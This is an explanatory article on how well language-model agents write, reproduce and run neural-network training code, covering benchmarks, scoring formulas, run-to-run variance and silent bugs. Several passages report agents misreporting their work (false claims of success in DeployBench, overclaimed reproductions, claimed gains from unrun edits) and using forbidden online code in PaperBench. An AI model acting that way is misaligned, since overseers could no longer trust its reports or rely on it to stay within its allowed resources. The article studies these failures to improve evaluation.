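# How well language models write code for training neural networks, and where they fail

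## What does training a neural network involve, and how are language models tested on it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training means feeding the network batches of examples and changing the weights slightly after each batch so that the outputs move closer to the right answers. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learned to predict text. Code is also text, and these models now write many kinds of programs, including those that train other neural networks. In 2023, researchers began measuring how well the models do this, mostly with small problems about images, tables and text. They have since moved on to testing them on the code that trains language models.

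### The parts of a training program

*Quickstart* is the introductory tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Its program trains a neural network to recognise ten kinds of clothing in small greyscale pictures. It runs in 34 seconds but has the same main parts as a program that trains a language model for weeks.

The program first downloads a public collection of labelled pictures in two parts, 60,000 for training and a separate test set, and then feeds the training pictures to the network 64 at a time. The programmer decides which examples to use, how to turn them into numbers and how to split them. The split needs the most care. The network never trains on the test set, which is called held-out data, so its accuracy there is an estimate of its accuracy on new pictures. A programmer who compared ten versions of the program on the test set and kept the best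 would partly be choosing the version that happened to suit those pictures, and its score would be too high. Most projects therefore reserve a third part of the data, the validation set, for such choices and use the test set once, at the end. The tutorial has no validation set.

The architecture, or layout of the function, comes next. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so the network takes in 784 numbers. One layer of weights turns them into 512 numbers, a second turns those into another 512, and the last produces ten scores, one for each kind of clothing. The three layers have 669,706 weights in total. The programmer chooses the type, number and width of the layers. A larger network can capture finer distinctions, but it takes longer to train and may memorise the training pictures.

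The loss is a single number that measures the network's errors, and the goal of training is to lower it. The tutorial uses cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, averaged over the batch. A network that has learned nothing gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 1/10, for a loss of −ln(1/10) ≈ 2.303. The first loss in the tutorial's printed output is 2.298. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommends comparing the first loss with the expected value as an early check on the code.

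Backpropagation calculates, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss and how steeply. The optimiser then moves each weight a small step in that direction. The programmer chooses the optimiser and the step size, called the learning rate, which is 0.001 here. The network barely learns in the time available if the rate is too low, and the loss jumps about or grows if it is too high.

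The training loop takes a batch, computes the predictions and the loss, runs backpropagation, updates the weights, and repeats. One pass through the 60,000 pictures is called an epoch and takes 938 updates. The programmer chooses how many epochs to run, and the tutorial uses five. After each epoch, the program evaluates the network by running the test pictures through it without changing the weights and calculating the percentage of correct answers, which was 32.9% after the first epoch and 65.2% after the fifth. Finally, the program saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint. The file doesn't include the code for the architecture, so any program that loads it must first build the same architecture.

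### Why this code is hard to check

A programmer can test a sorting function by comparing its output with a correct answer written beforehand. The tutorial's 65.2% accuracy can't be checked this way, because no one knows beforehand exactly what accuracy the network should reach. The loss was still falling when the program stopped, so more epochs would probably have raised the accuracy, but the only way to learn by how much is to run them. This uncertainty can also hide mistakes. Karpathy points out that a misconfigured network seldom crashes. It trains but performs a bit worse, which to an observer looks just like the result of a poorly chosen learning rate.

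Each check also takes computing time. Half a minute is negligible, but the seven training tasks in *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) have limits of 40 to 120 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and one long run can use up all the time allowed.

Chance also affects the score, because the weights start at random values and the order of the examples is usually random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two seeds give slightly different scores. The tutorial sets no seed. An earlier printout from PyTorch ends at 65.4%, and a copy of the tutorial at Drexel University ends at 64.7%, although the library version and the hardware may also have differed.

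To measure the effect of chance, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, some runs passed 95%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. He then split the test set into halves. The run that scored best on one half scored below average on the other, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. The high-scoring networks were hardly better overall and had happened to suit a particular set of test pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Picard (2021) found a gap of 0.5 points between the best and worst of 50 random seeds, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that researchers widely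 treat a difference of that size as significant.

Jordan's result holds for networks that have trained for long enough. After short training, runs that did well on one half of the test set tended to do well on the other half too, so some of the variation between runs reflected real differences in quality that arose by chance. This may matter for language models' scores, because they often have to work under tight time limits. But a chance improvement is specific to one checkpoint, and someone who runs the same code with another seed will not reproduce it.

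### What an agent adds to a language model

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it can write a training program but cannot run one. Any accuracy it reports for that program is therefore a guess. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it writes files, runs commands, reads the output and chooses its next step. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory and search procedure.

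Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *MLAgentBench*, describe the loop in three steps. The model reads its notes and the files, then picks an action, such as editing or running a script. The environment carries out the action and returns whatever the script printed. The scaffold adds the action and the output to the notes, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits its work or runs out of time. The scaffold also made the model fill in a "Fact Check" entry before every action, because in early trials models claimed improvements from files they had edited but never run.

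Scaffolds differ mainly in how they search. The one in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) runs one experiment at a time, keeps the change if the score beats the best so far, and otherwise reverts it. This shows the effect of each change, but it discards changes that help only in combination with others. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, use a branching search. At each step, their scaffold either tries to repair a broken version of the program or builds on the best version so far.

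It is unclear how much the choice of scaffold matters. *Prime Agent* (2026) tested three recent models with two scaffolds each on a research task lasting several days and found little difference between the scaffolds relative to the noise. But it had only two or three runs per scaffold, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

When an agent tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the best score, it is selecting for lucky random seeds, whether or not any variant is better. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that guards against this. It first runs the unchanged baseline (the starting code that the agent has to improve) with several seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance. It credits an improvement only when the gain clearly exceeds that variation, and it reruns the top candidates on new seeds. The agent must also be unable to rewrite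 the scoring program. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) lists this among the conditions under which automated research loops are useful, along with a limit on the resources each trial uses and results that arrive soon enough to guide the next attempt.

### Ways of keeping score

Tests of ordinary coding rely on unit tests, small checks that a piece of code returns the right output for given inputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems with such tests, on the grounds that comparing text with a model answer fails when many different programs do the same job. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a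 problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten attempts of which three pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong if the tests miss its errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold and corrected some faulty reference solutions, and the pass@1 of the models of that time fell by up to 19.3%. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses pass@1 as its main metric. For training code, unit tests can show that a loss function computes the right quantity, but not that the trained network performs well.

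Some benchmarks therefore score the trained network and compare the result with people's. MLE-bench takes its tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and checks whether the agent's result would have earned a medal against the human entrants. When the product is a piece of research, there may be no single number to compare, so graders use a rubric, a list of separate requirements that each earn points, or experts review the code and write-up as they would a colleague's paper. Some benchmarks replace the expert with another language model, which is much cheaper, but the model may not be able to tell sound work from a plausible report.

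### The average run and the best run

Kampa and colleagues ran seven agents five times on each of their seven tasks in April 2026. One task was to train a small language model on Shakespeare, scored in bits per character, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 2.086 and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.096, but GPT-5.5's best run scored 1.973, compared with 2.055 for Opus 4.7's best.

The average score is more relevant to someone who will run an agent once. The best score is relevant to someone who can make five attempts and reliably pick the best one, as a researcher looking for one good method often can. The best score also favours agents whose results vary more (GPT-5.5's scores on this task were about three times as spread out), and it improves with the number of attempts, so a best of five and a best of fifty are not comparable. Pass@1 and pass@5 differ in the same way. The NanoGPT speedrun,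 a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, addresses the problem by averaging. In the version that *Prime Agent* used, a record counts only as the mean of eight seeds.

An average over only the runs that worked can mislead unless the success rate is reported with it. On the Shakespeare task, for example, two of the five runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved checkpoints that the scoring program could not load, and Kampa and colleagues averaged the other three.

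### Gain over the baseline and share of the gap

Scores on different tasks come in different units, and two formulas are in common use to make them comparable:

gain = (score − baseline) / baseline

share of the gap closed = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

The reference is usually a strong human or published result. Suppose the baseline reaches 50% accuracy, the agent 60% and an expert 70%. The gain is 10/50, or 20%, and the share of the gap closed is 10/20, or 50%. When lower scores are better, the gain changes sign, but the share formula still works. Zhao and colleagues apply the share formula to training times. If the old record is 300 seconds, the new one is 240 and the agent's script takes 285, the agent has recovered a quarter of the speedup.

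The two formulas can rank the same results quite differently. The table applies both to Claude Opus 4.7's average scores on three of the tasks from Kampa and colleagues, with percentages calculated from the baselines, scores and references they report.

| Task | Baseline | Opus 4.7 | Reference | Gain | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (accuracy) | 0.343 | 0.690 | 0.627 | 101% | 122% |
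| Predicting a property of molecules (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.848 | 10% | 49% |
| Time-series forecasting (squared error, lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 | 0.375 | 2% | 88% |

The gain depends heavily on how weak the baseline is. Image classification supplies almost half of Opus 4.7's overall score on the seven tasks, largely because the starting code for that task was so poor. The share of the gap avoids this problem but becomes unstable when the gap is small. In forecasting, the typical variation between runs of Opus 4.7 is 0.0035, which changes the share by 39 percentage points. The share also depends on where the reference comes from. Kampa and colleagues took their references from published work done under other conditions. The reference for molecules comes from a combination of models with about 993 million weights, so a share of 49% on that task may be a better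 result than it looks.

### Kinds of task, and the first benchmark

The tests differ in how much they leave to the agent. In the narrowest, the agent implements a given method. Zhao and colleagues, for example, provide the script of one speedrun record and a description of what the next record-holder changed. In tasks like those of Kampa and colleagues, the data and the measure are fixed, and the agent chooses the architecture, the optimiser and everything else in the training script. In speed-up tasks, the agent gets working code and a target that the result must still reach, and has to find out where time is being lost. The speedrun tasks become speed-up tasks when the description is left out. In the freest tasks, the agent chooses the experiments for a research question. *MLR-Bench* (2025) is an example, and its instructions have to state that the agent must not invent data.

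More freedom does not always make a task harder, since cutting seconds from a script that experts have already tuned can be harder than producing a passable small study. But the order roughly matches what practitioners expected. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who all expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation work such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

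MLAgentBench, an early test of this kind, mixed several of these types in 13 tasks, from improving an image classifier to training a language model on 10 million words. Huang and colleagues counted a run as a success if it beat the starting code by 10%. They gave each agent eight runs per task, most of them limited to 50 actions and five hours. The best agent used Claude 3 Opus, a model from February 2024, and succeeded in 37.5% of runs. Its results ranged from eight successes on the task with a table of house prices to none on the language model task.

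The 10% rule was hard to apply to some tasks because they had no starting model to improve on, and the caption of one results table still contains a question about how to compute an improvement in that case. The results also list a success rate for the baseline, which was 40.0% on one task and 42.9% on another. Apparently chance alone was often enough to meet the 10% threshold on those tasks, so the 50% success rate of two agents on the second task is weak evidence of skill.

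Agents have improved a great deal since 2023. In runs by Kampa and colleagues in April 2026, 239 of 245 attempts produced a valid trained model, and Opus 4.7's average score beat the baseline by more than 10% on five of the seven tasks. The tasks and baselines differ from those of 2023, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from the two sets of results.

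## Can a model turn a published method into working code?

Models can usually write code that resembles a published method, but they seldom reproduce the paper's results with it. In a test from September 2026, the best of four agents reproduced the central result of 5 out of 33 machine-learning papers whose authors had released no code. Agents do better when the code already exists, although they often have trouble getting it to run.

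### Writing one missing function

In the smallest tests, the model has to fill in a piece removed from a paper's published code. ResearchCodeBench (2025) uses recent machine-learning papers, and SciReplicate-Bench (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 functions from 36 papers on language processing. The model gets the passage that describes the algorithm and the function's name, inputs and outputs. Xiang and colleagues removed all randomness from the code, so a correct function should return the same outputs as the original. A model solves a task only if its function matches the original on all ten test cases.

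The models of early 2025 solved 3% to 8% of the tasks when given only the passage and the function's inputs and outputs. The best result was 39%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a scaffold of two agents, one that searched the paper and its references and one that searched the surrounding code and ran trial versions. Almost all of the improvement came from the code agent. Claude solved 32% with the code agent alone and 5% with the paper agent alone, which makes sense because the function has to fit into a program that the model has no other access to.

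Xiang and colleagues conclude that models understand algorithms better than they implement them, but their evidence of understanding is weak. They had each model write a comment for every step of its code, and GPT-4o compared these comments with the steps of the original. The average score was 0.73 out of 1, even without either agent. However, the models took the steps from the passage in the paper, so they could have scored well by paraphrasing it.

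Models fail partly because papers often omit details such as the batch size, how to avoid dividing by zero, or when to stop training. When Xiang and colleagues supplied the missing details and corrected those that contradicted the code, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 22% to 47%. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini (on its low setting) gained only 5 and 4 points, so poor descriptions caused only some of their failures. Some of the remaining failures may be valid code that was marked wrong, since two correct ways of computing a loss can give slightly different numbers.

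### Replicating a whole paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gave agents 20 papers to replicate from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to write all the code from scratch, including a script that ran the experiments. They could use the internet, but not the original code or anyone else's replication. The graders ran the script on a fresh machine, so agents got no credit for results they had typed into a file beforehand.

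A paper reports many results, and an agent may reproduce only some of them. Starace and colleagues therefore wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree that splits the whole paper into narrower and narrower requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements, each graded pass or fail.

One of the papers introduces Functional Reward Encodings (FRE), a method of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns which actions earn numerical rewards. One path through its rubric runs as follows:

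1. The submission reproduces the paper.
2. It implements the necessary methods.
3. It implements the FRE architecture.
4. It implements the encoder–decoder, a pair of networks within that architecture.
5. It implements the encoder.
6. The encoder rescales each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down, which sorts the rewards into 32 bins.

Even the last item is incomplete. The 32 bins are numbered 0 to 31, but a reward of exactly 1 gives 32, so the programmer has to add a rule for that case.

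Each requirement has a weight, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Suppose a requirement has two parts with weights of 1 and 3. A submission that scores 100% on the first part and 50% on the second gets (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4, or 62.5%, for that requirement. Scores are averaged this way up the tree to give one score for the paper.

The final items are of three types. Code items check whether the source code looks correct, execution items check whether the script ran an experiment, and result items check whether the outputs agree with the paper. The FRE rubric has 306 code items, 124 execution items and 7 result items. Across all 20 papers, only 566 items, about 7%, concern results. Their weights may make them count for more than 7% of the score, but an agent can still earn substantial credit without reproducing any result.

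The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score at release, 21.0%, with a limit of 12 hours and one A10 graphics processor. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored under 10%. Most of the models stopped early. When Starace and colleagues changed the scaffold to remove the option to stop and prompt the models to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, reversing their ranking.

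Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because it uses their best attempts and apparently o1's average. The humans also worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants. Still, their score suggests that a skilled person would fall far short of 100% in about a week of full-time work.

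Later scores labelled PaperBench may not be comparable with these. *DeepCode* (2025) tested its system on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on that variant, and its scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark were only weakly correlated. OpenAI's December 2025 safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex used a ten-item version of PaperBench.

### What an automated judge can miss

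Experts needed tens of hours to grade one submission, so Starace and colleagues had a language model, o3-mini, do the grading for about $66 per submission. On replications of five papers that people had also graded, its accuracy against the human grades was 83%, compared with 48% for random guessing. If the model is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, its errors partly cancel out over hundreds of graded items, but a general tendency to accept plausible code would inflate the scores.

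The judge also sees only part of the evidence. If the code is too long for the model's input, the judge reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant, so it can miss errors in the others. For result items, it reads the script, the log and the outputs, but not the rest of the source code. A program that just printed the paper's numbers might pass these items, though it would probably fail many of the code items. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such loopholes.

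In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by checking one number per paper. Before the agent starts, they choose a result that supports the paper's central claim and decide how close the agent must come to it. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, traces the agent's number back to the run that produced it and can recalculate it from the saved outputs. A number copied from the paper scores zero. Even so, the judge agreed with human graders only about as well as PaperBench's judge did on single items.

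### Partial and full reproduction in 2026

The newest results show that an agent can earn substantial partial credit yet fully reproduce few tasks. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 93 tasks in 12 research areas, including many outside machine learning. The best of ten agents had a partial score of 59% but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (14%). On 71 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. Easy items may partly explain the gap between partial scores and full reproductions. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which also grades replications with rubrics, notes that most agents complete set-up items whatever source material they have, and that training and comparing methods is harder. An agent with 59% of the points may therefore not have done most of the difficult work.

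Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, and found that success depended heavily on what the authors had released. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of papers with public code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the papers without code, at 15%. Across all four agents, 13 of 132 attempts without code succeeded. As a rough human comparison, they cite a long replication effort from 2019 that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code, although the papers and conditions were different.

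The agents' most common fault was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before using computing time on it. Computing time was not the main obstacle. Each agent had a budget matched to the experiment, up to 96 hours on an H100 processor, and the average failed attempt used 29% of it.

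These rates may understate what the best models can do, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. They also ran each agent only once per paper. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. No one repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines, so some of these misses could be due to the random seed or to an error in the paper.

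### Getting released code to run

An agent that has a paper's code still needs a machine that can run it. CORE-Bench, an earlier test of rerunning released code, used only papers whose code was known to work, and recent models have almost reached its maximum score, according to Salunkhe and colleagues. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by starting the agent on a new cloud computer without graphics drivers. The agent gets a paper and its code, and must install everything the code needs without using Docker, a tool for running ready-made software environments.

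The 51 tasks come from research published between 2008 and 2025. Twenty-five are in AI, 19 in computer systems (such as databases and operating systems), and 7 in scientific computing. The agent has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. Afterwards a hidden program runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments, for example a single epoch of training. It searches the log for crashes and missing software, then checks that the experiment produced the expected outputs. Wang and colleagues passed every task with their own set-up scripts, confirming that all 51 are possible.

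They tested five models in June 2026, all with the same scaffold and one run per task.

| Model | All 51 tasks | 25 AI tasks | Failed runs | Failed runs that the agent ended itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 52.0% | 25 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 32.0% | 27 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 16.0% | 37 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 8.0% | 45 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 0.0% | 47 | 42 |

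The top two models differ by only two tasks, which could easily be chance, but the gap between them and the bottom two is much too large to be chance. All five models failed on 19 tasks, each of which combined at least two problems, such as incompatible packages and a missing graphics driver. SILT, a systems paper from 2011, relies on a software library that has since changed. GPT-5.4-Mini replaced some of the old names and gave up. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that translated the old commands into modern ones, changed eight other files, and passed.

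Every model used more text on its failed runs than on its successful ones. After a command failed, agents in successful runs read the logs or changed the command 53% of the time, compared with 36% in failed runs, where agents more often waited or tried the same thing again.

### Knowing when the work is complete

In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped by itself before reaching its limit on time or steps. It reported success in 60 of these and partial success in another 32. Wang and colleagues count both as mismatches with the hidden test, but the 60 false reports of success are the more serious problem. Counting the other 32 seems harsh, because an agent that says its work is incomplete has not misled anyone.

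Most of these agents had tested their work. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini-3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran a meaningful check in all 32 of the failed runs that they ended themselves, but the check was too weak or tested the wrong thing. One task used AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training a small number of added weights. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library, tried it on a toy network, and reported success. The hidden test was to run the paper's own training script on 64 examples for three updates, and the script crashed because it needed a library for downloading language models, which the toy network had not needed and the agent had not installed.

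An agent that designs its own check is likely to repeat its oversights. If it doesn't realise that the experiment needs a library, it won't install the library or test for it. Wang and colleagues may have made this worse by asking for "a simple smoke test", such as a small demo, and telling agents not to run the full experiments. But they also told agents that someone would run experiments on the machine later, so a missing library was a real failure.

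Models also differ in how accurately they assess their own results. In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the judge confirmed 10. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, undercounted its successes overall, reporting 19 when the judge confirmed 27.

One remedy is to require evidence for each result separately. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent first lists the results of the paper it is replicating, then works on one at a time and records which run produced each number. It keeps its own outputs separate from the files that came with the paper. This should make omissions easier to notice if the initial list is complete.

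### Memory or understanding

A model may have seen a paper's code during training and could succeed by recalling it without understanding the method. Comparing results on papers from before and after the model's training cutoff, with similar difficulty and released materials, would test for this. None of the four main benchmarks here makes that comparison. SciReplicate-Bench and PaperBench each use papers only from 2024. Every agent in RECLAIM came out after the papers it had to reproduce. DeployBench compares old and new code, but it divides them at 2020, long before its models' training cutoffs.

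Two results give indirect evidence on whether memorised code helps. The agents in RECLAIM did worst on papers without public code, where there was no original code to memorise. The lack of memorised code could explain this, but those papers also require the most work, which could explain it too. In DeployBench, all five models did worse on code from before 2020, even though it had been public for longer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to outdated software, which could hide any benefit from memory.

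DeepSeek-V3's score on SciReplicate-Bench more than doubled when Xiang and colleagues supplied the missing details. This is evidence that DeepSeek-V3 was not recalling the original code, which would already have given it those details. Starace and colleagues thought memory had probably not affected their 2025 results, because the papers were so recent, but warned that it could inflate the scores of later models. They also found that the agent had used forbidden online material, such as a paper's original code, in 10 of 646 runs, and scored those runs zero.

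Agents often fail even when they are given the code, so memory alone is not enough for reliable success. How much it contributes to their successes is unknown. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it each year from new papers. This would allow a proper comparison if they also ran older models whose training data end before those papers appeared.

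## Which mistakes recur in generated training code, and why do they go unnoticed?

In an October 2026 test on real machine-learning projects, the leading coding agents' most common fault was writing code that did not do everything the task required. Agents can often fix an error that stops the program, because they can read the error message and try again. With a silent fault, the program finishes without an error message and prints a plausible score, but the score or the trained network is wrong.

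### Where faults arise and what they do

A fault can arise in any part of a training program. It may crash the program, waste time or memory, or stay silent.

| Part of the program | Crashes | Wastes time or memory | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A label of 10 when the classes run from 0 to 9 | Decoding every picture again in each epoch | Test examples in the training set |
| Architecture | A layer that expects 128 numbers gets 64 | Rebuilding the same mask at every step | No causal mask in a language model |
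| Loss | Backpropagation from a list of losses instead of one number | Computing a term whose weight is zero | Subtracting arrays of different shapes |
| Training loop | Running backpropagation twice on the same loss | Keeping the history of every past loss in memory | Never clearing old gradients |
| Evaluation | Passing probabilities to a function that needs class numbers | Storing gradients that no one will use | Leaving dropout on |
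| Saving and loading | Loading weights into a different architecture | Saving a full checkpoint after every update | Skipping weights whose names don't match |
| Hardware | Data and weights on different processors | Leaving the graphics processor idle | Rounding small weight updates to zero |

PyTorch adds each batch's gradients (the directions in which to move the weights) to those already stored, so a program that never clears them mixes gradients from old batches into every update. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training and should stop during evaluation.

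Crashes usually waste little time, because most happen in the first minute and point to a line of code. Loading errors can waste more. In 1GC-7RC, for example, the scoring program could not load some of the agents' checkpoints, and by then the training time had been used up. Wasteful code gives the right result, so only someone who knows roughly how long the run should take will notice it.

Many faults in generated code involve the shapes of tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass through a network. *Deep-Bench* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 421 faults in deep-learning functions written by GPT-4o, and 91 of them were of this kind. Most mismatched shapes cause a crash, but some do not.

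### A shape error that rewards the wrong answer

Suppose a network predicts one number for each of three examples. Its output is a column with shape (3, 1), while the targets are a plain list with shape (3). The programmer writes the mean squared error by hand:

```python
pred = model(x)                    # shape (3, 1)
loss = ((pred - y) ** 2).mean()    # y has shape (3)
```

PyTorch does not reject the subtraction. It applies a rule called broadcasting, which repeats the smaller dimensions until the shapes match, and so it compares every prediction with every target. If the predictions are 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are also 1, 2 and 3, the code produces nine differences instead of three:

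| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Prediction 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Prediction 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The squares add up to 12, so the perfect predictor has a loss of 12/9, or 1.33. A useless network that always outputs 2 has differences of 1, 0 and −1 in each row. The squares of these differences add up to 6 over the three rows, so its loss is 6/9, or 0.67, which is half that of the perfect predictor.

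The same thing happens with any set of targets. The faulty loss equals

mean of (prediction − average target)² + variance of the targets

The second term is fixed, and the first is smallest when every prediction equals the average target, so training teaches the network to ignore its input. The loss still falls at first and then levels off, much as it would with noisy data. Replacing `pred` with `pred.squeeze(1)` in the subtraction removes the extra dimension and fixes the bug. PyTorch's built-in version of this loss warns when the shapes differ, but the handwritten version doesn't.

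The same mistake can make a score wrong. On a test set with two equally common classes, a program that compares predicted and true classes in these two shapes gives every classifier 50% accuracy, even a perfect one.

### A language model that can see the answer

A language model trains on every position in a text at once. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", it receives "the cat sat on the" and has to predict "cat sat on the mat", so the right answer at each position is the input at the next position.

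Attention is the part of the network that lets each position use information from others. It gives every pair of positions a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The causal mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In PyTorch, one argument switches it on:

```python
out = F.scaled_dot_product_attention(q, k, v, is_causal=True)
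```

The default is `False`, so if the programmer leaves the argument out and supplies no other mask, the code runs without one. The consequences follow in order:

1. At "cat", the network can read "sat", the word it is supposed to predict.
2. Copying the next input is the easiest way to lower the loss, so the network learns to copy, and the loss falls towards zero.
3. The evaluation uses the same network and gives it whole texts, so copying works on held-out data too.
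4. When the model has to write new text, there is no next word to copy, and its output is poor.

Testing on held-out data usually reveals a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it doesn't reveal a faulty mask, because the network can also see the held-out text it is supposed to predict. Comparing the score with a known reference is more useful. The best agents in 1GC-7RC scored about 2 bits per character on Shakespeare, so a score of 0.1 on a similar task is a reason to check for a leak. A more direct test is to change the last word of a text and compare the network's outputs at all earlier positions, which stay the same if the mask works.

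### Preprocessing before the split

Data leakage can happen before training begins. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), a tool for finding leakage in Python notebooks, uses "overlap" for test examples that end up in the training data, "preprocessing" for preparing training and test data together, and "multi-test" for using one test set repeatedly.

Preprocessing leakage is easy to miss because the code splits the data correctly, but too late. Suppose a table has 100 rows, each with a yes-or-no label and 10,000 other yes-or-no values in separate columns. Every value, including the label, is set by a coin toss, so no column can predict the label. A program keeps the column that agrees with the label most often, then splits the rows into 50 for training and 50 for testing.

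A typical column agrees with the label in about 50 of the 100 rows, but the best of 10,000 will agree in about 69 by luck. If the program chooses that column before splitting the rows at random, the column agrees with the label in about 34 or 35 of the 50 test rows, and the program reports a test accuracy of about 69% on labels that no one can predict. If it splits first and chooses the column from the training rows alone, the column agrees in about 38 of the 50 training rows but only about 25 of the test rows, and the program correctly reports a test accuracy of about 50%.

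To fix the leakage, *LeakageDetector 2.0* recommends moving the line that splits the data above the preprocessing. The program should then calculate the values preprocessing needs from the training rows and apply the same transformation to both parts of the split.

How much the leak matters depends on whether the preprocessing uses the labels. Rescaling a column by its average over all rows doesn't, and with thousands of rows it may hardly change the score. But choosing columns by their agreement with the labels over all rows can produce a good score even when no column is related to the labels.

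In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built an agent for machine-learning contests and saw that generated scripts could leak test data, for instance by using statistics from the test set to fill in missing values. To prevent this, they had a language model check the preprocessing code before each run and rewrite it if it found a leak. They also added a check for scripts that ignore some of the supplied data files, which also causes no error.

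Such a checker only helps if the model can detect the leak. *Navigating Pitfalls* (2025) tested this with older coding models, including Code Llama and GitHub Copilot. They could detect the simplest case, scaling the data before splitting it, but did poorly when data from the same person appeared in both training and test sets. Some also rarely detected that a program had shuffled a time series, which lets the network train on data from after the period it is tested on. Newer models may well do better.

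### Which check exposes which fault

No single test can catch every silent fault, because the right output depends on what the code is for. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) makes the same point about the libraries that training code uses. But a few quick checks can catch different kinds of fault.

Overfitting one batch means training on a handful of examples until the network memorises them, which should bring the loss close to zero. Shuffling the labels destroys the link between inputs and answers, so a correct pipeline should do no better than chance on held-out data. Comparing the result with a known reference score can show that it is too bad or too good.

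| Fault | Overfitting one batch | Shuffled labels | Known reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting in the loss | Exposes it: the loss sticks at the variance of the targets | Misses it | Exposes it: the result is far too poor |
| Missing causal mask | Misses it: copying makes the check easier to pass | Exposes it if the text is random tokens | Exposes it: the result is far too good |
| Choosing columns before the split | Misses it | Exposes it: accuracy is above chance | May expose it |

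The programmer has to shuffle the labels before preprocessing. If the program has already used the labels to choose its columns, shuffling them afterwards breaks the chance correlation between columns and labels, and the check misses the leak. The check also misses leaks from preprocessing that doesn't use labels, such as rescaling. To find those, the programmer can change some test rows and see whether the prepared training rows change too.

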